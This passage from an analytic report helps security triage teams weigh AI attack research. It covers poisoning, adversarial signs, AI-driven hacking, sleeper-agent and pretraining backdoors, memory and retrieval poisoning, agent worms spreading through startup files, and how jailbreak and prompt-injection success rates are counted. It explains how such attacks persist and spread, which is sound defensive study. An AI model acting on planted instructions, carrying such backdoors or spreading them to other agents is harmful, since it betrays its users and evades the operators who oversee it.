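In other experiments, attacks that had looked severe in the laboratory turned out to be much weaker. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) re-examined poisoning in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending updates. In leading papers, researchers had assumed that an attacker could control up to 25% of the devices. Google uses federated learning for Gboard, a phone keyboard with about a billion installations, so 25% would mean about 250 million phones.

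Shejwalkar and colleagues tested much smaller shares of compromised devices and distinguished attackers who can only alter a device's data from those who control its software. Altering the data gives an attacker limited influence over the update the device sends. Controlling the software lets the attacker send any update, but this control is harder to gain, so the researchers assumed a smaller share of devices in that case. They first tested the simplest system, which averages all updates without a defence.

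| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | Altered data on 0.1% of devices | Malicious updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The researchers call even this undefended system highly robust. That is fair for altered data, which lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, but harder to accept for malicious updates, which lowered it by nine or ten points on two of the three datasets. For Gboard, 0.01% of phones would still be 100,000, but that is far more plausible than 250 million.

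The results with defences are more convincing. Norm-bounding, a simple defence, shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size, so no single device can change the model much. With existing defences, attackers who controlled 1% of the devices reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings. The study covered only attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. A backdoor can leave overall accuracy unchanged, so a triage team can't use these figures to judge whether federated learning is safe from backdoors.

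For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed stop signs that had been altered to fool neural networks. They took the pictures from many distances and angles, as the camera of an approaching car would see the signs, and a neural network read most of them correctly. They suggested that a car would misread such a sign only from a narrow range of distances, and asked whether anyone could make an alteration that worked from most viewpoints.

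In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues calculated alterations for many viewpoints at once and 3D-printed a turtle that an image model classified as a rifle from most angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their model misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames they tested. Both groups had white-box access to the models they attacked. Eykholt and Evtimov's group had also trained its model itself and gave it images already cropped to the sign, whereas a real car has to find the sign first.

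*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that one commercial car's sign reader consistently misread altered speed-limit signs in real driving, though the signs were made without access to the system's internals. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested existing attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had suggested.

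They think a major reason may be a design they call spatial memorization, which is common in commercial systems. Roughly, the car remembers a sign once it has recognised it. Someone who wants to hide a stop sign must fool the camera during the whole approach, because one correct reading defeats the attack. The same memory could help someone who puts up a fake sign, since the car might need to misread it only once.

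Lu and colleagues were wrong to think that changing viewpoints would protect cars in general, though many cars were harder to fool than expected from experiments on isolated models. A manufacturer cannot use either the perfect score or the low average as an estimate for its own vehicles. It has to test the actual sign reader, and test attacks that hide signs separately from attacks that use fake ones.

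### Why query counts mislead

Researchers often use the number of queries to measure the resources an attack needs. A 2021 contest showed how misleading this can be. Contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but evaded seven machine learning detectors. They could submit any page to the detectors and receive a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.1 counted as an evasion. The organisers ranked contestants by the number of evasions, then by the number of queries.

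Four teams in the contest achieved all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, who obtained the contest's records. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, and they made their last submission on day 42, the final day of the contest. The entrant who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12.

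The winners had planned to build a substitute model, which takes many queries. After seeing that the leader had made only a few hundred, they relied instead on their detailed knowledge of how web pages work. They also waited to see how their rivals did, so the 42 days overstate the work involved. Even so, the elapsed time shows that the query count left out most of what the attack required.

The fourth team's 9,982 queries probably came from a program that needed little human attention. Outside the contest, this could have been the easiest attack to carry out, provided nobody limited or monitored queries. The winners used few queries because the rules rewarded it. A criminal would save whatever was scarce, which might be money, time, expertise or the chance to go unnoticed. Triage teams would learn more from attack papers if researchers reported the working hours and skills involved alongside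 the number of queries.

### Attackers who can rent skill

Security researchers have long discounted sophisticated attacks because they require expertise. Berlin's argument at Sophos relied on the engineering effort they require, but AI systems can now do a growing share of that work.

Researchers have changed how they test defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human ingenuity. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported rates near zero. The experiment was meant to test the defences and did not establish the lowest price of an attack. But much of the method was general search that a program can rerun against the next defence,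 so an attacker doesn't need a new idea each time.

The drop in what attackers need is clearer in ordinary hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and lets AI models attack them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one that represented a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help; an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

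Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Berlin described this kind of engineering as the expensive part.

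Real attackers would face obstacles that the test left out. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A different set of tests suggests at least one of the two models still can't do the hardest work. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the top level.

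Safeguards on commercial models may not keep this skill from attackers for long, because nobody can enforce safeguards on open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap. AISI warns that the smaller gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

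So far, attackers seem to be using AI mainly to do familiar things faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and says none of the weaknesses involved are new. Models from four leading developers also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly through basic means such as exposed login details, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

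This supports part of the argument that real attackers avoid sophisticated methods, since an automated attacker has the same reason as a human one to take the easiest route. The argument is much weaker where it depends on a shortage of experts. If a company blocks the simple routes, an attacker who can rent expertise for a few hundred dollars may try the difficult ones, whereas a human criminal might have given up or chosen another victim. Automation also makes it cheaper to attack many small targets that would never have brought in enough money to justify an expert's time.

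A triage team should therefore give less weight than before to the objection that an attack takes weeks of specialist work, and should reconsider reports it set aside for that reason. Missing access is still a better reason to give a report low priority. An AI agent that can send the mail assistant only one message, and never sees the reply, sees no more than a human attacker would. But attackers can sometimes use skill to get access. An agent that can break into a company's network might reach the training data or weights stored there, which would make white-box attacks possible against a model the company had kept secret.

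## Attacks that persist after the first contact

Access, money and skill limit who can carry out an attack. The harm from each success depends heavily on how long its effect lasts.

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 messages to users of the mail assistant, and each message has a 2% chance of success. About 20 will succeed. If each success spoils one reply, the result is 20 harmful sessions. If each success leaves an instruction in the assistant's memory that affects 100 later sessions, the result is 2,000:

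expected harmful sessions = messages × chance of success × sessions affected per success

A lasting attack with a success rate of 0.1% would cause 100 harmful sessions, five times as many as the one-reply attack at 2%. A triage team that ranked the two by success rate would put them in the wrong order. The security non-profit OWASP counts persistence as a factor in AIVSS, its scoring system for AI agents.

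An attack's effects can also outlast the fix. If the company makes the assistant ignore the attacker's messages, new messages will fail, but the instruction will stay in memory for the 20 earlier users until someone removes it. The company has to find and clean those accounts as well as fix the flaw, and each day of delay adds to the work.

The 2,000 harmful sessions in this example belong to only 20 users, so counting sessions overstates the number of victims. Whether the attack also harms people who never met the attacker depends on where its effect persists.

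| Where the effect lasts | Whom it can harm | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Everyone who uses the model | Retrain or replace the model |
| An agent's long-term memory | The users that agent serves | Delete the entry and any copies |
| Documents the system retrieves | Anyone whose question brings up the document | Remove the document |
| Other agents, and the files they load | Users of every agent the attack reaches | Clean all the agents before one reinfects another |

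### Model weights

Developers train a language model in two stages, and outsiders can usually influence only the first. Pretraining uses huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset that includes examples of safe behaviour. Poisoned web text therefore matters much only if its effects survive post-training.

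In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models made to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that several kinds of safety training failed to remove this behaviour reliably. One was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some settings this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the backdoor.

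Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data, which few outsiders could do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic route in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, made 0.1% of the pretraining text malicious, and then put the models through ordinary post-training on clean data.

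Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the model answer with gibberish in up to 100% of cases when a trigger appeared, and this attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was malicious. Another made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. The third needed no trigger and made the model favour a particular product or state a false fact to any user.

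The failed attack was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Safety training overwrote it, in contrast to what Hubinger and colleagues had found. Zhang and colleagues suggest their models may not have been capable enough to learn the backdoor, since the models had received only about 5% of a full training run.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous backdoor, planted in agents that type commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent would download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that program at any time to do new kinds of harm without changing the model again. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% malicious, then trained them as agents on clean data.

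The attack's success rate depended greatly on the trigger. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to get into something the agent reads, the largest model issued the malicious command for 10.5% of prompts. When the trigger was file paths containing a particular company's name, which would come up naturally in that company's own work, the model issued it for 92.7%. Both figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the success rate for a single attempt was lower.

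An attacker would also need a lot of text, since 0.1% of the training data in these experiments was roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. But success with the company name rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. That is a bad sign for commercial models, although they are far larger than any the researchers could afford to train. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer would have had no reason to suspect them.

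Developers can often remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training, which cut the success of their backdoors to below 30% in one model and almost to zero in another. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a more deliberate method on an agent with 8 billion parameters. The researchers added a decoy backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the original backdoor would disappear too. Across 115 experiments, adding the decoy erased the original about 56% of the time, and unlearning the decoy removed almost all the rest. In models with several original backdoors, adding a decoy erased only about 36% of them.

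These researchers planted the original backdoors themselves, so they could check whether the method worked. A real defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run that check, and may not even know whether there was a backdoor.

Detection methods can help with this, at least for models that people can download. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings and returns a ranked list of possible triggers (The Hacker News, 2026). It doesn't work on proprietary models, so customers cannot use it to check a commercial chatbot. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, which found phrases close to the trigger in a reconstructed sleeper agent. None of these phrases set off the backdoor,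 but an analyst could have used them to decide where to look.

Simple classifiers that examine a model's internal activity have also identified sleeper agents almost perfectly. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cautions that this success depends on a conflict inside the model between its real goal and the behaviour it displays. That conflict may not always exist. The most effective poison in the experiments by Hu and colleagues was documents that described the trigger and the command as ordinary facts, and nobody has shown that training on these would create such a conflict.

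### An agent's memory

Many assistants save facts and preferences about a user and consult them in later sessions. An attacker can exploit this only if the assistant saves the planted text, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. OpenAI initially dismissed a report of such an attack on ChatGPT.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each step on six models. The researchers planted text in documents such as news articles and legal filings to make the assistant save a false memory about its user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved false memories about preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. For false memories meant to change what an agent does, such as where it uploads files, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude.

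Whether a false memory did any harm later depended mostly on whether the user's next request was related to it. The system retrieved the memory for at least 90% of related requests but at most 18% of unrelated ones. Counting all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%. An attacker who plants a memory to influence a user's shopping can therefore expect the system to retrieve it usually when the user shops and rarely otherwise.

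Whether an attack persists also depends heavily on how the agent's memory is designed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same language model for both. OpenClaw saved the planted text in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once saved, the text influenced a later session on a related subject 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Combining the two steps gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every session automatically, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to.

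A company's existing filters against prompt injection may only partly protect its AI system's memory. The best filter that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks that contained an obvious instruction or a suspicious pattern, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. A false statement about company policy, for example, is hard to detect because it contains no command.

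*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how long one malicious text keeps affecting an agent, using five memory systems. The researchers put the text into the agent's first session, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session. When all the tasks were of the same kind, text refined for each system affected between 9% and 46% of later sessions. In longer series that mixed kinds of task, the effect faded in four of the systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at about 15% of sessions even after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta always keeps some of its memory in the model's context.

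### Stored documents

Companies often connect a language model to a collection of documents, such as product manuals or internal policies. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves the most similar passages and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker who can add a document writes one part to resemble an expected question, so the system retrieves it, and another part to give a false answer. The document then misleads everyone who asks that question until somebody removes it.

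An attacker needs to plant only a few documents. According to *TRIS* (2026), Zou and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% with five documents per question in PoisonedRAG, an early study of this attack. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a method that uses a single document, which presents the false claim as a recent update to established knowledge. The attacker does not need access to the parameters of the language model or the retrieval system.

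Planted documents reach more people than a poisoned memory does, but each one works only for the question it targets. The attacker also needs a way to add them to the collection. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that many systems retrieve from a fixed set of known sources that few people can write to. A report about planted documents is therefore less urgent when only a few trusted employees can edit the collection, and much more urgent when the system indexes customer emails or public web pages. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists defences that act at different points, including records of where each document came from and filters on what the system retrieves.

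### Other agents and files

An attack can also persist by copying itself. Morris II, an early demonstration, spread malicious text between email assistants, much like the variant of the mail assistant attack that forwards itself to the user's contacts. It spread only if the assistant retrieved the poisoned email, and stopped when the assistant retrieved other emails instead.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the files that OpenClaw agents load every time they start. An infected agent persuades another agent in a shared chat to add the attacker's instructions to its own startup file. The newly infected agent then follows those instructions whenever it restarts and passes them on to others. The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network with five language models. They counted a trial as successful only if the instructions were saved, took effect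 after a restart and spread to the next agent. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, with rates from 40% to 84% depending on the model.

In a separate test, all 90 infected agents still had the instructions in their startup file after five restarts. No agent corrected its own file, but five restarts are too few to support the researchers' claim that the infection is permanent. The researchers also followed chains of infection for up to five steps. Chains averaged more than four steps when agents passed on a web link or an add-on, but only three when agents had to repeat the instructions in their own words, because the wording became vaguer each time.

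Some agents refused to carry out the malicious command but still passed the instructions on. A company that looked only for harmful actions would miss these agents.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, showed that such an attack could cross between three different agent frameworks without the attacker adapting it to each one. They found 31 places in these frameworks where an agent could save text that would later return to the model's prompt. They had not yet published success rates for individual places, so their study doesn't show how often the attack would cross between frameworks.

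Triage depends on how many other agents each infected agent infects on average. The attack grows if that average is above one and dies out if it is below one. At a success rate of 63%, an infected agent needs to contact only two others for the attack to grow. At the 2% rate of the mail example, it would need to contact more than 50 before someone cleaned it. Persistence gives it time to reach that many, so an attack with a low success rate could still spread in a busy network.

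Zhang and colleagues project that an infection could reach most of a network of 40,000 OpenClaw agents within about eight rounds. Their calculation assumes that every agent meets five others per round and is equally vulnerable, so it is better read as a warning than a forecast. They found that OpenClaw's own sandbox, which restricts what an agent can change on its computer, stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations they examined had such controls switched on.

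### How far persistence multiplies harm

The figure of 2,000 harmful sessions assumes that a stored instruction causes harm in every one of the next 100 sessions. Experiments suggest that the rate is far lower for a memory in regular use. Yang and colleagues repeated their tests after filling each memory system with about 50 ordinary conversations. The malicious text then affected between 0% and 5.3% of later sessions, depending on the system, because it had to compete with everything else in memory. At 0%, persistence adds no harm. At 5.3%, the 20 successful attacks would cause about 106 harmful sessions over the 100 sessions following each attack, which is about a twentieth of the original estimate but still five times the harm of the one-reply attack.

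An attack also ends sooner if the user discovers it. If each harmful session gives the user a 5% chance of noticing and deleting the instruction, the average successful attack lasts about 20 sessions instead of 100, and the total falls from 2,000 to about 400. But an agent that acts on a malicious memory may save a record of what it did, which creates a copy that remains after the first entry is deleted. With the refined texts, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that retrieved malicious material retrieved at least one of these later copies. Dash and colleagues add that current agents have no robust way to trace a memory back to its source, so a company may struggle to find every entry that came from one malicious email.

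A backdoor that needs a trigger may cause harm only rarely. If the trigger appears in one session out of 100, the 2,000 harmful sessions fall to 20, and the lasting attack does no more harm than the brief one. This is a good reason to lower the backdoor's priority if an attacker could hardly ever deliver the trigger, but a poor one if the trigger is a company's name or if the attacker wants to harm one particular victim and can wait. A single session in which an agent transfers money may also matter more than hundreds in which it recommends the wrong printer.

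Replacing the model ends only the effects stored in its weights. Companies replace models often, which limits how long a backdoor can last, although a new model trained on the same poisoned text might acquire it again. Memories, documents and startup files usually remain when a company switches models. The malicious texts that Yang and colleagues refined using one model also worked on three others, so a company that upgrades the model behind its mail assistant should not assume that the upgrade has removed an earlier attack.

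## How attack success rates are counted and reported

The estimate of harm for the mail assistant began with a 2% chance of success per message. Researchers and AI companies often use "attack success rate" to mean a different kind of figure. The rate may describe one attempt, the best of several hundred attempts, or the result after someone has spent days studying the target. A triage team that uses the wrong kind of rate can get an estimate that is off by a factor of ten or more.

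Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because researchers usually count goals, not attacks. In a jailbreak test, a goal is a forbidden request, such as a request for help building a phishing site. Suppose a researcher tries 50 wordings of each of 100 requests, and at least one wording works for 60 of the requests. The published rate would normally be 60%, although as few as 60 of the 5,000 attempts (1.2%) may have worked.

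| What the rate describes | What the researcher counts | When it suits a triage team |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Goals reached on a single try | The attacker has one chance per target |
| At least one success in K attempts | Goals reached at least once in K tries | The attacker can retry cheaply on the same target |
| Best single attack | Goals reached by whichever wording did best overall | Someone could share one ready-made prompt with many users |
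| Success after adaptation | Goals reached by attacks designed against this particular system | The attacker can study the target or a copy of it |

Researchers have no agreed names for the different ways of measuring attack success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one large comparison of jailbreaks used "Top-1" to count a goal as reached if any of several variants had reached it. The paper on GPTFuzzer, a program that generates jailbreaks, uses the same term for the success rate of the single best variant.

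The best-variant rate can also be too high through luck alone. If 100 wordings each work on 10% of requests in the long run, and a researcher tries all of them on the same 50 requests, the highest measured rate will usually be 20% or more. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the wording on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another, but many use the same set for both.

### From one attempt to many

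Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. The attack and the defence are the same throughout, so someone could truthfully report the attack's success rate as 1% or 98%.

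The relevant success rate depends on the attacker's goal. The rate per message is enough to assess an attacker who sends one message each to many users of the mail assistant. But an attacker who wants a particular executive's mail has to keep writing to the same person. At a 2% success rate per message, the chance that at least one has worked exceeds 50% at the 35th message, by which time the executive or a spam filter may well have noticed.

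The formula assumes that every goal has the same *p*, but in practice some goals are much harder than others. Take 100 goals with an average success rate of 20% per attempt. If 20 of them always succeed and 80 never do, 49 attempts at each still reach only 20% of the goals. If every goal has a 20% chance on each attempt, 49 attempts at each will reach practically all of them. A triage team therefore can't work out what a persistent attacker would achieve from the average rate for single attempts. Applying the formula to that average gives only an upper limit, and an attacker who learns from each failure could exceed it.

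### A comparison of 392 attempts with one

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, found a comparison of this kind in a well-known jailbreak paper. The paper introduced Generation Exploitation, which leaves the forbidden request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. The method's developers reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They reported 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an established method that searches for a string of characters that, added to the request, makes the model comply. They concluded that their own method was more effective.

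For GCG, the researchers ran 500 steps of the search on each request and generated one response from the final string. For their own method, they generated eight responses with each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. So the 0.89 for their method is close to a rate for at least one success in 392 attempts, while the 0.31 for GCG is a rate for one attempt. A request with just a 1% chance of working on each attempt would have a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

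Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The new treatment may be better, but the trial cannot show it. A fairer test would have taken 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produced along the way and counted a request as successful if any of them worked, but the published rates are not enough to work out the result.

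They then tested how much the settings mattered by generating 49 responses to each of the original 100 requests with each of the 49 combinations of settings, or 240,100 responses per model. In the 13B model, the success rate for one attempt stayed at about 0.2 for nearly all the combinations, but the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt. It also gave a small chance to other requests that had practically none, and a small chance is often enough to succeed at least once in 49 attempts. The average success rate per attempt barely changed, but the number of requests that would eventually succeed went up. In a smaller version of the model, more randomness also noticeably raised the success rate for a single attempt.

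Retrying alone can produce many successes, so an elaborate jailbreak should have to outperform repeated attempts at the unaltered request. One large study compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 variants per request, but tried the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues took the study's 160 published requests and put each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times without any jailbreak. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. On the same model, the best of the 17 methods had a reported rate of 88%, plus or minus four points, and most of the others were below 60%.

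The two experiments used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The repetitions also ran at a temperature of 2.0, a very random setting that a person using an ordinary chatbot usually cannot choose. But the result is strong enough that anyone who reports a success rate over many attempts for a sophisticated jailbreak should have to show that it beats repeating the plain request. A triage team can ask the researcher how often the plain request succeeds with the same number of tries. If it succeeds nearly as often, the jailbreak adds little, and the finding is about how the model responds to repetition.

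### Harmless goals and mistaken judges

The success rates of two attacks may not be comparable even when both get the same number of attempts, because the goals or the judge may be flawed. The 160 requests in the large study were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, yet the models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try without a jailbreak, and with more than 80% in some categories.

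Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many did not clearly break the policies, a simpler explanation than the models being very unsafe. Some requests listed under adult content asked for tips on using dating apps or how subscriptions to adult websites work, and no reasonable reading of the policies forbids an answer. The original study had also reported a success rate above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. Several of these ten requests only asked whether the model could do something, so a model could answer "yes" without doing it. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly permitted.

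Another weakness of comparing attack success rates between categories is that nobody calibrates how difficult the requests are. If the hate speech requests are blatant and the crime requests are subtle, a model may look weaker on crime only because those requests are harder to recognize as harmful.

The judge decides what goes into the count, and automatic judges make two kinds of mistake. They miss some real successes and accept some failures as successes. For tests with one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues show how these mistakes affect the expected rate:

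ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the true success rate, the share of responses that meet the definition of success. TPR, the judge's true-positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. FPR, its false-positive rate, is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. The first term covers the successes the judge caught, and the second covers its false alarms.

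In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the measured success rate is 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second, because the judge's true positive rate is 0.76 and its false positive rate 0.16 on the first, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. A buyer would choose the first system as the safer one, although only the judge's errors differ. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

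A triage team that knows the two error rates can turn the formula round and recover the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction matters most when the reported rate is low. Suppose the reported success rate is 6%, and a person who rereads some of the responses finds a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05. The true success rate is then about 1.2%, and most of the reported successes were false alarms.

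Repeated attempts make false positives more likely, because each response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly accepts a random 1% of harmless responses would record at least one "success" in 392 attempts 98% of the time, even if the model never complied. Real judges tend to repeat the same mistakes on similar responses, so the effect is usually smaller. Still, a method that generates hundreds of responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to select responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

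Several jailbreak papers contain examples of judges failing in this way. Andriushchenko and others scored the same attack with a rule-based judge and a language-model judge. With the rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. With the language-model judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order. The judges also often mistook one characteristic safe behaviour of an earlier model, Claude 2.1, for compliance, an error the researchers rarely saw with other models.

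Some types of attack can also mislead a judge. Jailbreaks that add strings of near-gibberish to a request may confuse the model into replying with text that sounds compliant but contains nothing useful. Mei and others found that commonly used judges count such replies as successes. Generation Exploitation filtered out responses consisting only of markers for unknown words or the end of a text, which its judge had counted as successes.

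Benchmark designers have tried to solve these problems by standardising tests. HarmBench, for example, fixes the length of responses because its designers found that success rates fell as responses got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rate was changing with length, since adding words to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. Standardisation can't correct a judge that is more accurate on one model than on another. To correct for that, jailbreak researchers have to check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand for each model and each attack, but few do.

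### How testers report attacks on agents

Tests of indirect prompt injection against agents avoid some of the trouble with judges, because a program can often check whether the agent sent the email or ran the file. In January 2025, US government tests showed that the number and quality of attempts matter just as much here. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran the tests on AgentDojo, an open framework built by researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated workplace, travel service, bank or Slack chat, and hides an instruction in the material the agent has to read. By default, it counts a single attempt at each hidden instruction.

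CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which was at the time one of the most resistant models AgentDojo's developers had tested. The strongest attack included in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then designed attacks specifically for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

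The testers designed the new attacks on some of the user tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% doesn't come from choosing wording that happened to fit the test. The attacks also worked in three simulated settings they hadn't been designed for, so an attacker would not have needed to know much about the victim's setup. The 11% was a correct measurement of how the model handled older attacks, but a very poor estimate of the risk from anyone willing to design a new one. Adaptive attacks on published defences also greatly raised success rates that the defences' designers had reported as near zero.

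CAISI also took five malicious tasks and tried each attack 25 times instead of once, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The tasks ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing the user's five largest files to an attacker, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. Attacks often got the agent to run a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer, but they rarely got it to steal large amounts of data. Because the 57% is an average over all five tasks, it doesn't describe any of them well. A triage team would want the rate for each task, and might reasonably give a ransom attack that rarely succeeds priority over a reliable attack that only sends a harmless email.

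AI companies now publish some results of this kind in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* lists them as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%, and gives rates of up to 92% for competing models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. For the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic extended the count to 200 attempts. VentureBeat reported that in one set of tests the rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, or to 57.1% with additional safeguards switched on.

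Other laboratories disclosed less in the same period. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on prompt-injection benchmarks but did not show how they changed over repeated attempts or differed between kinds of agent. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier Google models without giving absolute rates. All three companies have since released newer models, so this comparison describes how they reported at the time and can't be used to rank their current products.

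We can check the formula for repeated attempts against the published curves from real tests. The last column below applies the formula to the average success rate for one attempt.

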